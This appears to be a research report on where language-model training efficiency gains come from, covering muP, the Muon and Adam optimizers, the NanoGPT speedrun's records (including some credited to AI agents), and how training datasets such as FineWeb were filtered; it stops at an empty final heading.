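If muP works, a developer can find good settings on a small network and copy them to a large one. Yang and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They shrank the width to 256, which left about 40 million weights, and trained the small network 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. The search took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The same 467 trials on the large network would have taken about 11 times as much compute as the final run.

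The resulting model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with GPT-3's original settings. On a range of benchmarks it did about as well as the 13-billion-weight GPT-3, which took roughly twice as much compute to train. The comparison with the retrained model was imperfect, because that model mistakenly used a different method of encoding positions. The muP model also needed higher numerical precision, since its training kept breaking down without it.

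GPT-3's settings were also easy to improve on. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that changing only the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe made training a 100-million-weight model up to 2× faster. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably came from better settings, which muP made practical to find.

A smaller test on German-to-English translation is a fairer comparison because both methods had the same compute for tuning. The budget allowed either five trials on the full network or 64 on a network a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median BLEU score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with muP. The 25th percentile was 33.62 with direct tuning and 35.27 with muP, so muP mainly helped when the search was unlucky. When the researchers copied settings from the small network without muP, training failed.

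### Where the transfer of settings holds

The theory covers only changes in width. In tests on Transformers, settings also transferred fairly well to larger batches, longer training and deeper networks, but transfer to deeper networks worked only with pre-normalization, and the best scale for the starting weights changed with depth. Dropout and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, did not transfer well, because the right amount depends on dataset size, which muP does not account for.

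According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent studies find that muP's learning-rate transfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it requires adjusting the weight decay. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes how researchers have also extended muP to other architectures and optimizers.

The method is useful only if the best learning rate settles down at a small width while the loss keeps improving at larger ones, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why this happens. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) partly explains it by proving that, in networks without nonlinear functions, the best learning rate under μP approaches a fixed value above zero as width grows, whereas under standard scaling it drifts toward zero. Real networks depend on nonlinear functions, so for them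 the evidence is still mostly experimental.

A developer can also predict good settings without the theory. Wen and colleagues searched for the best settings at 12 combinations of network size and data, fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict settings for a network with 1.2 billion weights. For AdamW, the loss with the predicted settings was within 0.003 of the loss from a full search at that size. They describe such fits as common practice for large models. This approach needs searches at several sizes instead of one, but it can also account for the amount of data.

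### How Muon changes the weights

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the ratio by the learning rate to get the weight's step. Without the averaging, the ratio would be just the sign of the gradient. Adam computes each weight's step separately, regardless of the weight's place in the layer.

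Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in October 2024, treats a layer's whole table of weights as one matrix. It first adds up recent gradients in a momentum matrix,

M_t = β·M_{t−1} + G_t

where G_t is the current gradient and β is slightly below 1. Any matrix can be written as

M = U·Σ·Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ holds the factors by which M stretches each input direction. These factors are the singular values. Muon replaces all of them with 1, which is called orthogonalization, and updates the weights W with learning rate η:

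W_{t+1} = W_t − η·U·Vᵀ

Jordan inspected the updates that SGD and Adam make in Transformers and found that a few directions dominate them. He speculated that orthogonalization helps by strengthening directions that matter for learning but are small in the ordinary update.

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be far too slow. Muon instead uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. After scaling the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, it repeats

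X ← a·X + b·(X·Xᵀ)·X + c·(X·Xᵀ)²·X

Each round leaves U and V unchanged and turns every singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. With a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00. Very small values take longer, and 0.01 reaches only 0.31 in five rounds. Jordan therefore tuned the constants to 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which bring 0.01 to 0.70 in five rounds. Larger values end up between about 0.7 and 1.3 instead of at 1, but experiments showed no harm.

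The extra computation is small in large training runs. With five rounds, it is at most 5m/B of the total, where m is the width and B the number of tokens in a batch. For a run like that of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, this is about 0.5%.

### Whether the derivation or the speed trial came first

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, published a derivation of the orthogonalized update about two weeks before Muon set a record for training speed. They started from the idea that an optimizer should lower the loss as much as possible without changing the network too much, which they expressed as choosing the update Δw that minimizes

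g·Δw + (λ/2)·‖Δw‖²

where g is the gradient, λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖Δw‖ measures the size of the update. The answer depends on how one measures size. Ordinary distance gives gradient descent, and the largest change to any single weight gives the sign-based update behind Adam.

They proposed measuring an update to a weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the update can stretch an input. Limiting this norm limits how much the layer's output can change, much as muP does, and the best update under this measure is a multiple of U·Vᵀ. They proved for a simple linear model that the spectral norm gives an upper limit on the loss after an update, and minimizing that limit gives the same update. They also showed that Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, reduces to this update when its running averages are switched off.

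Jordan's account supports the view that theory came first. He credits Bernstein and Newhouse with sending him their paper, which recommended Newton-Schulz iteration, and says Bernstein had been posting about a closely related algorithm for several months before Muon. Bernstein and Newhouse also say in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* that Muon used their methods. Muon set the record on October 15, 2024, in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

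The derivation alone did not produce a good optimizer, though. David Carlson and colleagues used orthogonalized gradients in 2015, and Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried them again in 2022, but the 2022 version performed worse than well-tuned SGD with momentum. It applied momentum after orthogonalization, and Jordan found that applying momentum first works better. He also found by experiment that AdamW should handle the embeddings and the output layer. A theory that Bernstein and others had published earlier in 2024 implies the exception for embeddings, but apparently not the one for the output layer.

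It is also unclear whether the derivation explains Muon's success. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* reports that Muon follows the theoretically best direction more accurately than related optimizers, but that this accuracy alone does not explain how well these optimizers perform. Muon's central step still counts as insight-driven under this report's definition, because the argument for it came before the successful trial, but the details that made Muon competitive came from guided trial.

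### How much compute Muon saves

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Cesista, who contributed to Muon's development, describes the gain as up to 2×.

Wen and colleagues thought such figures were too high because researchers tend to tune their new optimizer more carefully than AdamW. Eight of the ten claims they list are for a gain of 2×. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each optimizer's settings separately, on networks with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data.

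No optimizer was more than 1.4× as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest, including Muon, all treated weights as matrices, but their advantage shrank to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, Muon was no better than AdamW with Nesterov momentum, a decades-old refinement. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights and the Chinchilla ratio.

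The other optimizers in the study show that a theoretical origin does not guarantee better performance. Sophia, which approximates Newton's method, was introduced with a claimed 2× gain but showed no significant advantage in networks below 0.5 billion weights. Lion, which came from an automated search over update rules, was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, and it used less memory.

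Muon did better in larger tests in 2026 than predicted. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers at NVIDIA on networks with 8 to 72 billion weights and trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, consistently beat AdamW, and an improved SOAP slightly outperformed Muon. Their advantage over AdamW was clearest with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse and the other two did not.

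The two studies may differ because of batch size. Wen and colleagues used batches far below 100 million tokens, and they noted that another group, using even smaller ones, had found Muon weaker than some variants of AdamW. Tuning may also contribute to the difference. The NVIDIA team matched the size of the optimizers' steps so that it could carry learning rates over from one to another, but Wen and colleagues warn that even similar optimizers can need very different settings. A developer could also avoid AdamW's problem by using smaller batches, but training on a large cluster would then be slower, so part of Muon's advantage is that it saves time rather than FLOPs.

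In small networks, Muon can need less data than AdamW but more training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers on two small language models and two image classifiers. With equal data, Muon did better in every main comparison. With equal time, it did better on images but worse on language, because the optimizer took up over half of the training time in the standard implementation. This overhead should be much smaller in large runs, and NVIDIA reports very little slowdown when training the large models Kimi K2 and Qwen3 30B with Muon.

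Developers of some leading open models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-5, have adopted Muon, which is good evidence that it helps in practice. The size of the gain is still uncertain. If it multiplied with the other gains in the MIT estimate, a 1.1× gain would give Muon a log share of about 1%, and a 2× gain would give it about 8%.

### Adam and its faulty proof

Adam spread much further than Muon has, although the theory published with it was wrong. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it with a proof that it converges to the best solution on convex problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues found an error in the proof and built a simple problem on which Adam fails.

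In a version of their example, x can vary between −1 and 1. The gradient is 4 at every third step, which pushes x down, and −1 at the other two, which pushes it up. The downward push is stronger overall, so the best answer is −1. But Adam divides each gradient by the typical size of recent gradients, which makes the steps nearly equal in size. With certain settings, the two wrong steps outweigh the right one and x ends up at 1, the worst possible answer.

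Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version, AMSGrad, but most developers kept using Adam because it worked well on real networks. The flawed proof had little to do with Adam's success. Bernstein and Newhouse trace Adam's update to RMSprop, which Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton presented in 2012 as a way of using only the sign of the gradient with small batches of data. Adam is therefore best described as trial and error guided by a sensible idea about step sizes. Muon's convergence proof also followed its practical success. *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz* shows that a few rounds of the Newton-Schulz iteration are nearly as good as exact orthogonalization, which practitioners had already found by experiment.

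### Theory as a way of making search cheaper

Yang and colleagues found the learning rate for GPT-3 by random search rather than deriving it from theory, but muP let them run the search on a network 168 times smaller. Running all 467 trials on the full network would have brought the compute for tuning and training to about 12 times that of one training run. With muP, the total was 1.07 times, an 11-fold saving. A compute-equivalent gain would not include this saving because it counts only the final run.

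This figure exaggerates the practical saving, because nobody would have run 467 trials at full size. Without muP, developers would have run fewer trials or guessed, and accepted worse settings. Some of muP's benefit therefore appears as a lower loss in the final run, but an analyst who saw only the chosen learning rate would probably attribute the improvement to trial and error.

Muon may similarly reduce search. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, four of AdamW's settings needed retuning as networks and datasets grew, while only the learning rate did for Muon. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, Muon with Moonshot's adjustment can reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW. These may not be the best values for Muon, but reusing them spares developers a new search.

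Reliable transfer also helps researchers judge new ideas. An idea that works in a small network may fail in a large one only because its settings no longer suit the larger size, and a scaling rule can keep researchers from rejecting it for that reason. Some ideas still help less at larger sizes, as the matrix-based optimizers did even after careful tuning. Nobody knows how much compute such rules have saved across the field, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use on experiments that never become a finished model.

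## The NanoGPT speedrun: 77 improvements classified one by one

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon set a record, has a public history of what changed with each new record. In April 2026 METR labelled 77 of these records by where the idea came from and how obvious it was. This classification is close to the count needed to separate understanding from trial and error, but METR did not ask how people had found the ideas.

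### How the contest works

Contestants train a language model of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text reaches 3.28. The target comes from Karpathy's 2024 replication of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes and counts as the first record. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) let contestants change the architecture, the optimizer and the code, but not the stream of training text. Results vary from run to run, so contestants must repeat a run enough times to show that the average loss meets the target.

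Each new record builds on the code of the last one, so the gains multiply. By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

### Where the ideas came from

METR labelled the records with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The first set of labels concerns the origin of the idea.

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
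| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or software library | FlashAttention 3 | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted | Based on existing work, with significant changes | Skip connections in the pattern of U-Net, an image-processing network | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented | Core idea arose in the contest | Muon | 1.6× | 14% |

The three factors multiply to 32× rather than 31×, possibly because of rounding and two re-timings of record 21 that added about five seconds.

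The first 20 records, set by January 2025, gave a 15× speedup, or 78% of the total on a log scale. METR found that they mostly brought the code up to date with existing research, and that Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the 57 later records were inventions, but all 57 together gave only about 2.1×. Muon's first record accounts for about half of the gain from inventions on a log scale.

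The second set of labels describes depth, or how non-obvious the idea was. The gains in the table are for the examples only.

| Depth | Meaning | Example | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | A new library version or a changed setting | Upgrade to PyTorch 2.5 | 1.09× |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases during training | 1.02× |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from another area | Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the model extra information for each pair of neighboring tokens | 1.06× |
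| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | Muon | 1.26× |

According to METR, shallow and moderate changes together gave roughly 21× of the 31× speedup, or about 89% on a log scale. That leaves about 1.5× for the deeper ideas. This fits the record times, in which the gains from the three deeper ideas that METR singles out (Muon, Bigram Hash Embedding and Paired Head Attention) multiply to 1.37×.

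### Which parts of training improved

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) sorts the records by the part of training that changed. Architecture contributed the most. Gundlach also had Claude label each record with one category, although many records combine several changes.

The contest measures time rather than FLOPs, but Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOPs, with everything else contributing a factor of only about 1.1. Jordan's figures for early 2025 support this estimate. By then, the time had fallen 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 3, and training tokens had fallen almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

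But three PyTorch upgrades and a switch to lower-precision numbers gave a combined speedup of 1.19×, which is more than the 1.1×, and none of them should have changed the FLOP count much. Either other changes made the average FLOP slower, or the FLOP estimates, which Gundlach obtained from AI models, are slightly off.

Gundlach estimates that FLOP efficiency grew about 1.6× a year, by spreading a gain of about 30× over the seven years since GPT-2 came out in 2019. Over the contest's 22 months, the 31× speedup would be about 6.5× a year. The longer period makes more sense for most of the gain, because contestants were largely catching up with research that others had done since 2019, but the shorter period is right for ideas invented during the contest.

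The 1.6× is very close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach derives from the MIT study for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close. But the MIT figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to Transformers, which GPT-2 already used. For 2019 to 2023, the years both figures cover, the MIT experiments predict a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks don't carry over to larger models, and that the MIT study missed some innovations.

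### Records set by AI agents

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Companies had built all four agents specifically for research and optimization.

| Agent | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | More efficient distribution of work across chips, and better gates on skip connections | 1.012× |
| Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation combined into one | 1.009× |
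| Aster | Better patterns of memory access | 1.005× |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter sequences early in training | 1.013× |

Together, the four records gave a 1.04× speedup, about 1% of the total on a log scale. They cut the time by an average of about 1.0% each, compared with 1.4% for the other 42 records from the same period. METR rated none of the four as deep, but cautions that four randomly chosen human records from those months might look similar. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

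Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. In mid-2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of one record and asked them to match the next. Without hints, every agent recovered, on average, less than 20% of the human speedup. A year later, METR (2026) started six models from record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000 on tokens and computing time. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models found no speedup that held up when retested.

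The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' changes, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. But the maintainer's favorite change was a rewrite of the data-loading code, which GPT-5.5 made after studying how long each training step took.

Agents have also set records on a separate track, where contestants try to reach the target in the fewest steps and may change only the optimizer and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time, largely by combining and tuning methods that human contestants had published. In one phase, the agents could test only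 ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of those ideas improved on the baseline.

In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the test with newer models and no internet access, in case reading other people's entries had held the agents back. The best model, Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. The agents' best methods again resembled ones already in the literature. On this evidence, agents have searched productively but have not yet found a new principle in the contest.

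### What the labels leave out

METR's labels don't record how the inventors of an imported idea found it. Record 5, for example, combined four changes to cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, a gain of 1.47×. One was the squared ReLU, which Primer's automated search had found. Another was initializing some layers to zero, which Jordan describes as similar to muP, a product of theory. The other two were normalizing queries and keys and padding the embeddings. The record has a log share of 11%, which nobody can divide between theory and search without an ablation.

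How the improvements are divided into records also affects the result. The 1.26× for Muon covers only its first version. Later records came from improving the optimizer and spreading its extra work across the eight chips, which gave another 1.12× and 1.16×. Counted as one innovation, the three steps give a speedup of 1.63×, more than METR's figure for all inventions combined.

The speedrun's history contains only successes, but two leading contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. One said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both ran most of their experiments cheaply, often on a single chip, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

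Using a language model to label the records adds another uncertainty, because the model has only the finished code and the contributor's description, not the work that came before. METR asked Claude to estimate how long each record had taken. For the batch-size change in record 46, Claude estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40. Across six records, its estimates were only weakly related to the contributors' own. Judging how someone came up with an idea is probably at least as hard as estimating how long it took.

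It is also uncertain how much of the speedup applies to large models. Jordan agrees that some methods probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the size of its outputs. But many of the early gains carried over to a network 12 times as large. In October 2024 Jordan scaled the contest's code up to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense. This cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The 2.5× saving is smaller than the small model's speedup at the time, which was more than 3×, although the two comparisons use different measures of performance.

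### Recoding the records by how people found them

Reclassifying the records as insight-driven or search-driven would require evidence of what each contributor believed and tried before the first successful run. Ideas from outside the contest would be classified by how they were originally discovered, so the squared ReLU would count as search-driven no matter who introduced it to the contest. METR's interviews are detailed enough for a first attempt at classifying three of the records.

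Record 34's contributor found the improvement after spending about 20 hours looking at the validation text and at what individual attention heads were doing. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of the 2025 records, explains that several heads in a Transformer often do nothing except look at the previous token, and that attention uses a lot of compute to do this. The contributor added a component that uses little compute to mix a little of each token's representation into the next one, and tuned it in three to five hours. This record is insight-driven, with a gain of 1.007×.

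The idea for record 46, changing the batch size during training, was insight-driven and came from theory. The contributor was writing an article about critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches bring little further benefit, and had read nearly every relevant paper on Muon. The settings came from guided trial, as finding a good schedule took many experiments with the learning rate and batch size. Together, the idea and settings gave a gain of 1.020×.

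Record 58, Paired Head Attention, had almost no theory behind it. Its contributor tried about 30 ideas in roughly three days, and this was the one that worked. Of the three records, it is the closest to being search-driven, although the contributor chose which ideas to try. It also gave the largest gain, 1.032×. METR rates it as an invention and one of the contest's deeper ideas, so a high rating for novelty or depth does not mean anyone understood in advance why an idea would work.

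The same person can combine trial and error with understanding. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* advises readers to "optimize for many ideas over good ideas", but also to start from the data and study what the model is doing. One contributor, for example, ran an ablation to find the layer that mattered least, then removed it.

Interviews would be most useful for the later records. The two people METR interviewed set 25 of the first 82 records but account for only 12% of the speedup. Most of the early gain came from imported and adapted ideas, so classifying it would require tracing each idea's history outside the contest.

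A single record can also change the shares a lot. By October 2026 the time had fallen to 39.9 seconds, and Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then cut it to 6.7. That 6× gain accounts for about 30% of all progress since 2024 on a log scale. Brunborg used the computer's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

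Brunborg starts from earlier findings that language models learn little from text they have seen only a few times. The web contains many passages that repeat only occasionally, such as quotations from *Moby-Dick*. On several such passages, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record-setting model. If this reasoning came before the experiments, the record is insight-driven, and it outweighs all the inventions in METR's list. But the table draws on far more text than the model trains on, so part of the gain comes from extra data rather than a better way of learning.

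## Better training data

The speedrun's rules fix the training text, but companies that train large models choose their own. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Developers now start from crawls of the whole web, discard most of the text and add material written for training. In small networks, better data may have saved more compute since 2019 than all the changes to models, and researchers found much of that data by testing one candidate dataset after another.

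### Why better data counts as algorithmic progress

Most estimates classify all progress that doesn't come from more compute as algorithmic, so they count the compute saved by a cleaner dataset in the same way as the compute saved by a better optimizer.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues for treating data as a third category, which he thinks would contain a large part of what people now call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 even though he considers their architectures and training setups practically identical. He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, because newer models train on large amounts of material that resembles the benchmarks. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark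 measures that.

Millidge says he presents no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 comparison is not controlled, because Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better and training on more text takes more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls his case the best one for data. It adds that a gain of 10× a year would imply a million-fold saving in compute over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for the differences between their architectures to explain. But some studies that try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs still find very fast progress, so the essay leaves open whether data explains the gains.

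The answer also depends on how one measures performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measures it by the loss on two fixed collections of text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. Data chosen to help with exam questions may not lower that loss. Better data could therefore explain much of the progress on benchmarks but little of the 22,000× total.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

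Millidge suggested a test in which an old and a new model recipe are each trained on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment of this kind. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models from scratch on the combinations, using compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, to UltraFineWeb. They measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

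At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0× and the newest recipe 3.7×. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of the two factors. That ratio is hard to interpret because it would be the same for gains of 100× and 50× as for a gain of 2× and no gain (1×). On a log scale, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain and the recipe for 34%.

The 34% leaves out much of what model research has achieved. The period starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes the switch to the Transformer, the largest gain in the MIT estimate. Patel and Han also looked for the best network size for every combination, so correcting the ratio of data to model size does not count toward the 34%. They think model research contributed mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot show.

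The data comparison covered only public datasets, most of them selected from the same web crawls. It left out synthetic data and expert-written examples, on which companies now spend heavily.

### Two gains that overlap

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and from recipes are mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. If the gains were also independent when measured in compute, they would multiply to 44×, but the measured gain from changing both at once is 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

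Random error is unlikely to explain the gap. The reported range for the joint gain, one standard deviation either way, corresponds to 11× to 20× over the six years, but even the low ends of the ranges for data and recipes multiply to 26×.

The 88% is consistent with this because it describes scores, not compute. Effects that add in the score multiply in compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. That may not hold for very small models, whose answers to multiple-choice questions are often close to guesses. Interactions could also account for some of the other 12% of the variation. The MIT group found a similar shortfall when it combined small changes to the Transformer, so multiplying separate gains seems unreliable for data too.

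Because the two gains overlap, their shares depend on which comes first. Suppose both separate figures start from the 2019 combination. If the data changes first, it gives 12× and the new recipe only a further 1.25×, for a total of 15×, so data's log share is 92%. If the recipe changes first, it gives 3.7× and the new data a further 4× or so, which makes data's log share 52%. Data accounts for more than half either way, but the 66% figure is much less exact than it looks.

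### How FineWeb's designers chose their text

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They call the design "primarily empirical". At each stage, they trained networks with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the data and compared the networks' average scores on eight benchmarks. They trained over 70 networks, using about 80,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

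They started from 96 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a public archive. The archive's ready-made text files contained too many menus and other boilerplate, so the team extracted the text from the original pages, and a model trained on that text did better. Basic filters then removed adult sites, pages not in English and very repetitive text, leaving 36 trillion tokens.

The next step was to remove duplicates, which earlier research had linked to better models. The team used MinHash, which gives each document a set of short numerical fingerprints. Two documents share any given fingerprint with probability s, the fraction of their five-word sequences that they have in common. The team computed 112 fingerprints per document, in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight matched in at least one group. The probability of this is

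1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and over 99.9% for s = 0.9.

The team assumed that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots would work best, but this left only 4 trillion tokens, and the model trained on them barely improved. To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one network on the tenth of the text that the procedure had kept and another on text it had removed. The network trained on the removed text did better. Samples of the kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the procedure deleted them from the old one and kept the junk. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better results.

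The failed attempt also helped the team design new filters, because it had produced a good and a bad version of the same snapshot. They computed over 50 statistics for both versions, such as the average line length, and looked for values that were more common in the bad one. This gave them 16 candidate rules, and they used test runs to choose the best three. One discards pages where no more than 12% of the lines end in punctuation. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

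FineWeb therefore came mostly from guided trial and error. By inspecting the data, its developers explained one failure and got ideas about where to look for filters, but they used benchmark scores to decide what to keep.

### Plausible filters that did not help

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) made the comparison more systematic by fixing the training recipe and running 416 experiments with different datasets and amounts of compute. One set of experiments compared filters that judge each page with a formula or a model. Each score in the table is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

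| Filter | Basis for keeping a page | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules only | Language, repetition and similar features | 27.5 |
| PageRank | How likely other pages are to link to it | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | Whether its content differs from that of other pages | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | A numerical summary of its meaning | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | A language model's opinion of whether it is helpful | 28.6 |
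| Perplexity | How well a small language model predicts it | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | How confident a small language model is about its words | 29.2 |
| fastText | A simple classifier based on words and word pairs | 30.2 |

All seven additional filters have a sensible rationale, but three did worse than the basic rules, and the best, a fastText classifier, was one of the simplest. The classifier learns from examples of good and ordinary pages, and the results depended heavily on which good examples it was given. A larger network scored 35.7 when the good examples were Wikipedia articles and 37.5 when they were a mixture like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The highest score, 41.0, came from combining examples of instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality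 were of limited use for finding good training data.

*MiniCPM4* (2025) bases UltraFineWeb on a more explicit hypothesis: text that improves a language model should also make good examples for a classifier. This justifies the choice of examples by measured improvement, but does not explain what makes the text useful.

### Explanations of why filtering works

The usual explanation of these classifiers is that they find web pages resembling good text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is at best half right. An ideal classifier ranks a page x by the ratio

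p_good(x)/p_web(x)

where the numerator is the page's probability in the collection of good examples and the denominator its probability in the ordinary crawl. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 1% of both collections, while another makes up 0.2% of the good examples and 0.02% of the crawl. The first kind is more typical of good text, but the classifier ranks the second ten times as high because it is so unlike the ordinary web.

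In experiments with classifier-based filtering, stricter filtering usually raised the model's scores on a science test, but with some collections of good examples it made the model worse at predicting those examples. The explanation is that the classifier mainly screens out bad text and favors the good examples that least resemble the web. This explanation appeared about five years after OpenAI used such a classifier for GPT-3, so it cannot have guided the method's early development.

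FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, comes closer to being based on an understanding of what models learn from data. It followed earlier work suggesting that educational text is especially useful for training. A Llama 3 model rated 460,000 pages for educational value, with an emphasis on grade-school and middle-school material, and a classifier trained on those ratings then filtered FineWeb. With 350 billion training tokens, accuracy was higher than with FineWeb, rising from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The gain came partly from insight, because the idea preceded the experiments, although test runs determined the score a page needed to be included.

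Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has said that many past data improvements look like work that automated researchers could do just by testing datasets. The results of Li and colleagues support this. Across ten datasets, scores in networks of about 400 million weights correlated at 0.84 with scores in networks of 7 billion weights, which took almost 300 times as much compute. An agent could therefore reject many bad datasets by testing them on small networks.

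### Benchmarks that resemble the data

Researchers who choose training data by benchmark scores will tend to collect text that resembles the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did this deliberately, ranking web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and training models on the top 10%. Across more than 500 models, the average gain was 2.1× over the dataset from *DataComp-LM* and 4.7× over unfiltered data. These models did best on the targeted benchmarks but lost some broader ability. Models trained on pages selected for 39 other benchmarks were still competitive on the original ten, so the gain does not come only from preparing for a particular test.

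Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gains either. When Li and colleagues removed the passages that overlapped with MMLU, the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

The same change in training data can improve results on one test and worsen them on another. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on FineWeb, but were generally worse at predicting ordinary web text and social media. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. A test of legal or medical knowledge might have reversed that result. Patel and Han's 12× gain is for general English questions and may not apply to other skills.

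### Data gains at larger scale

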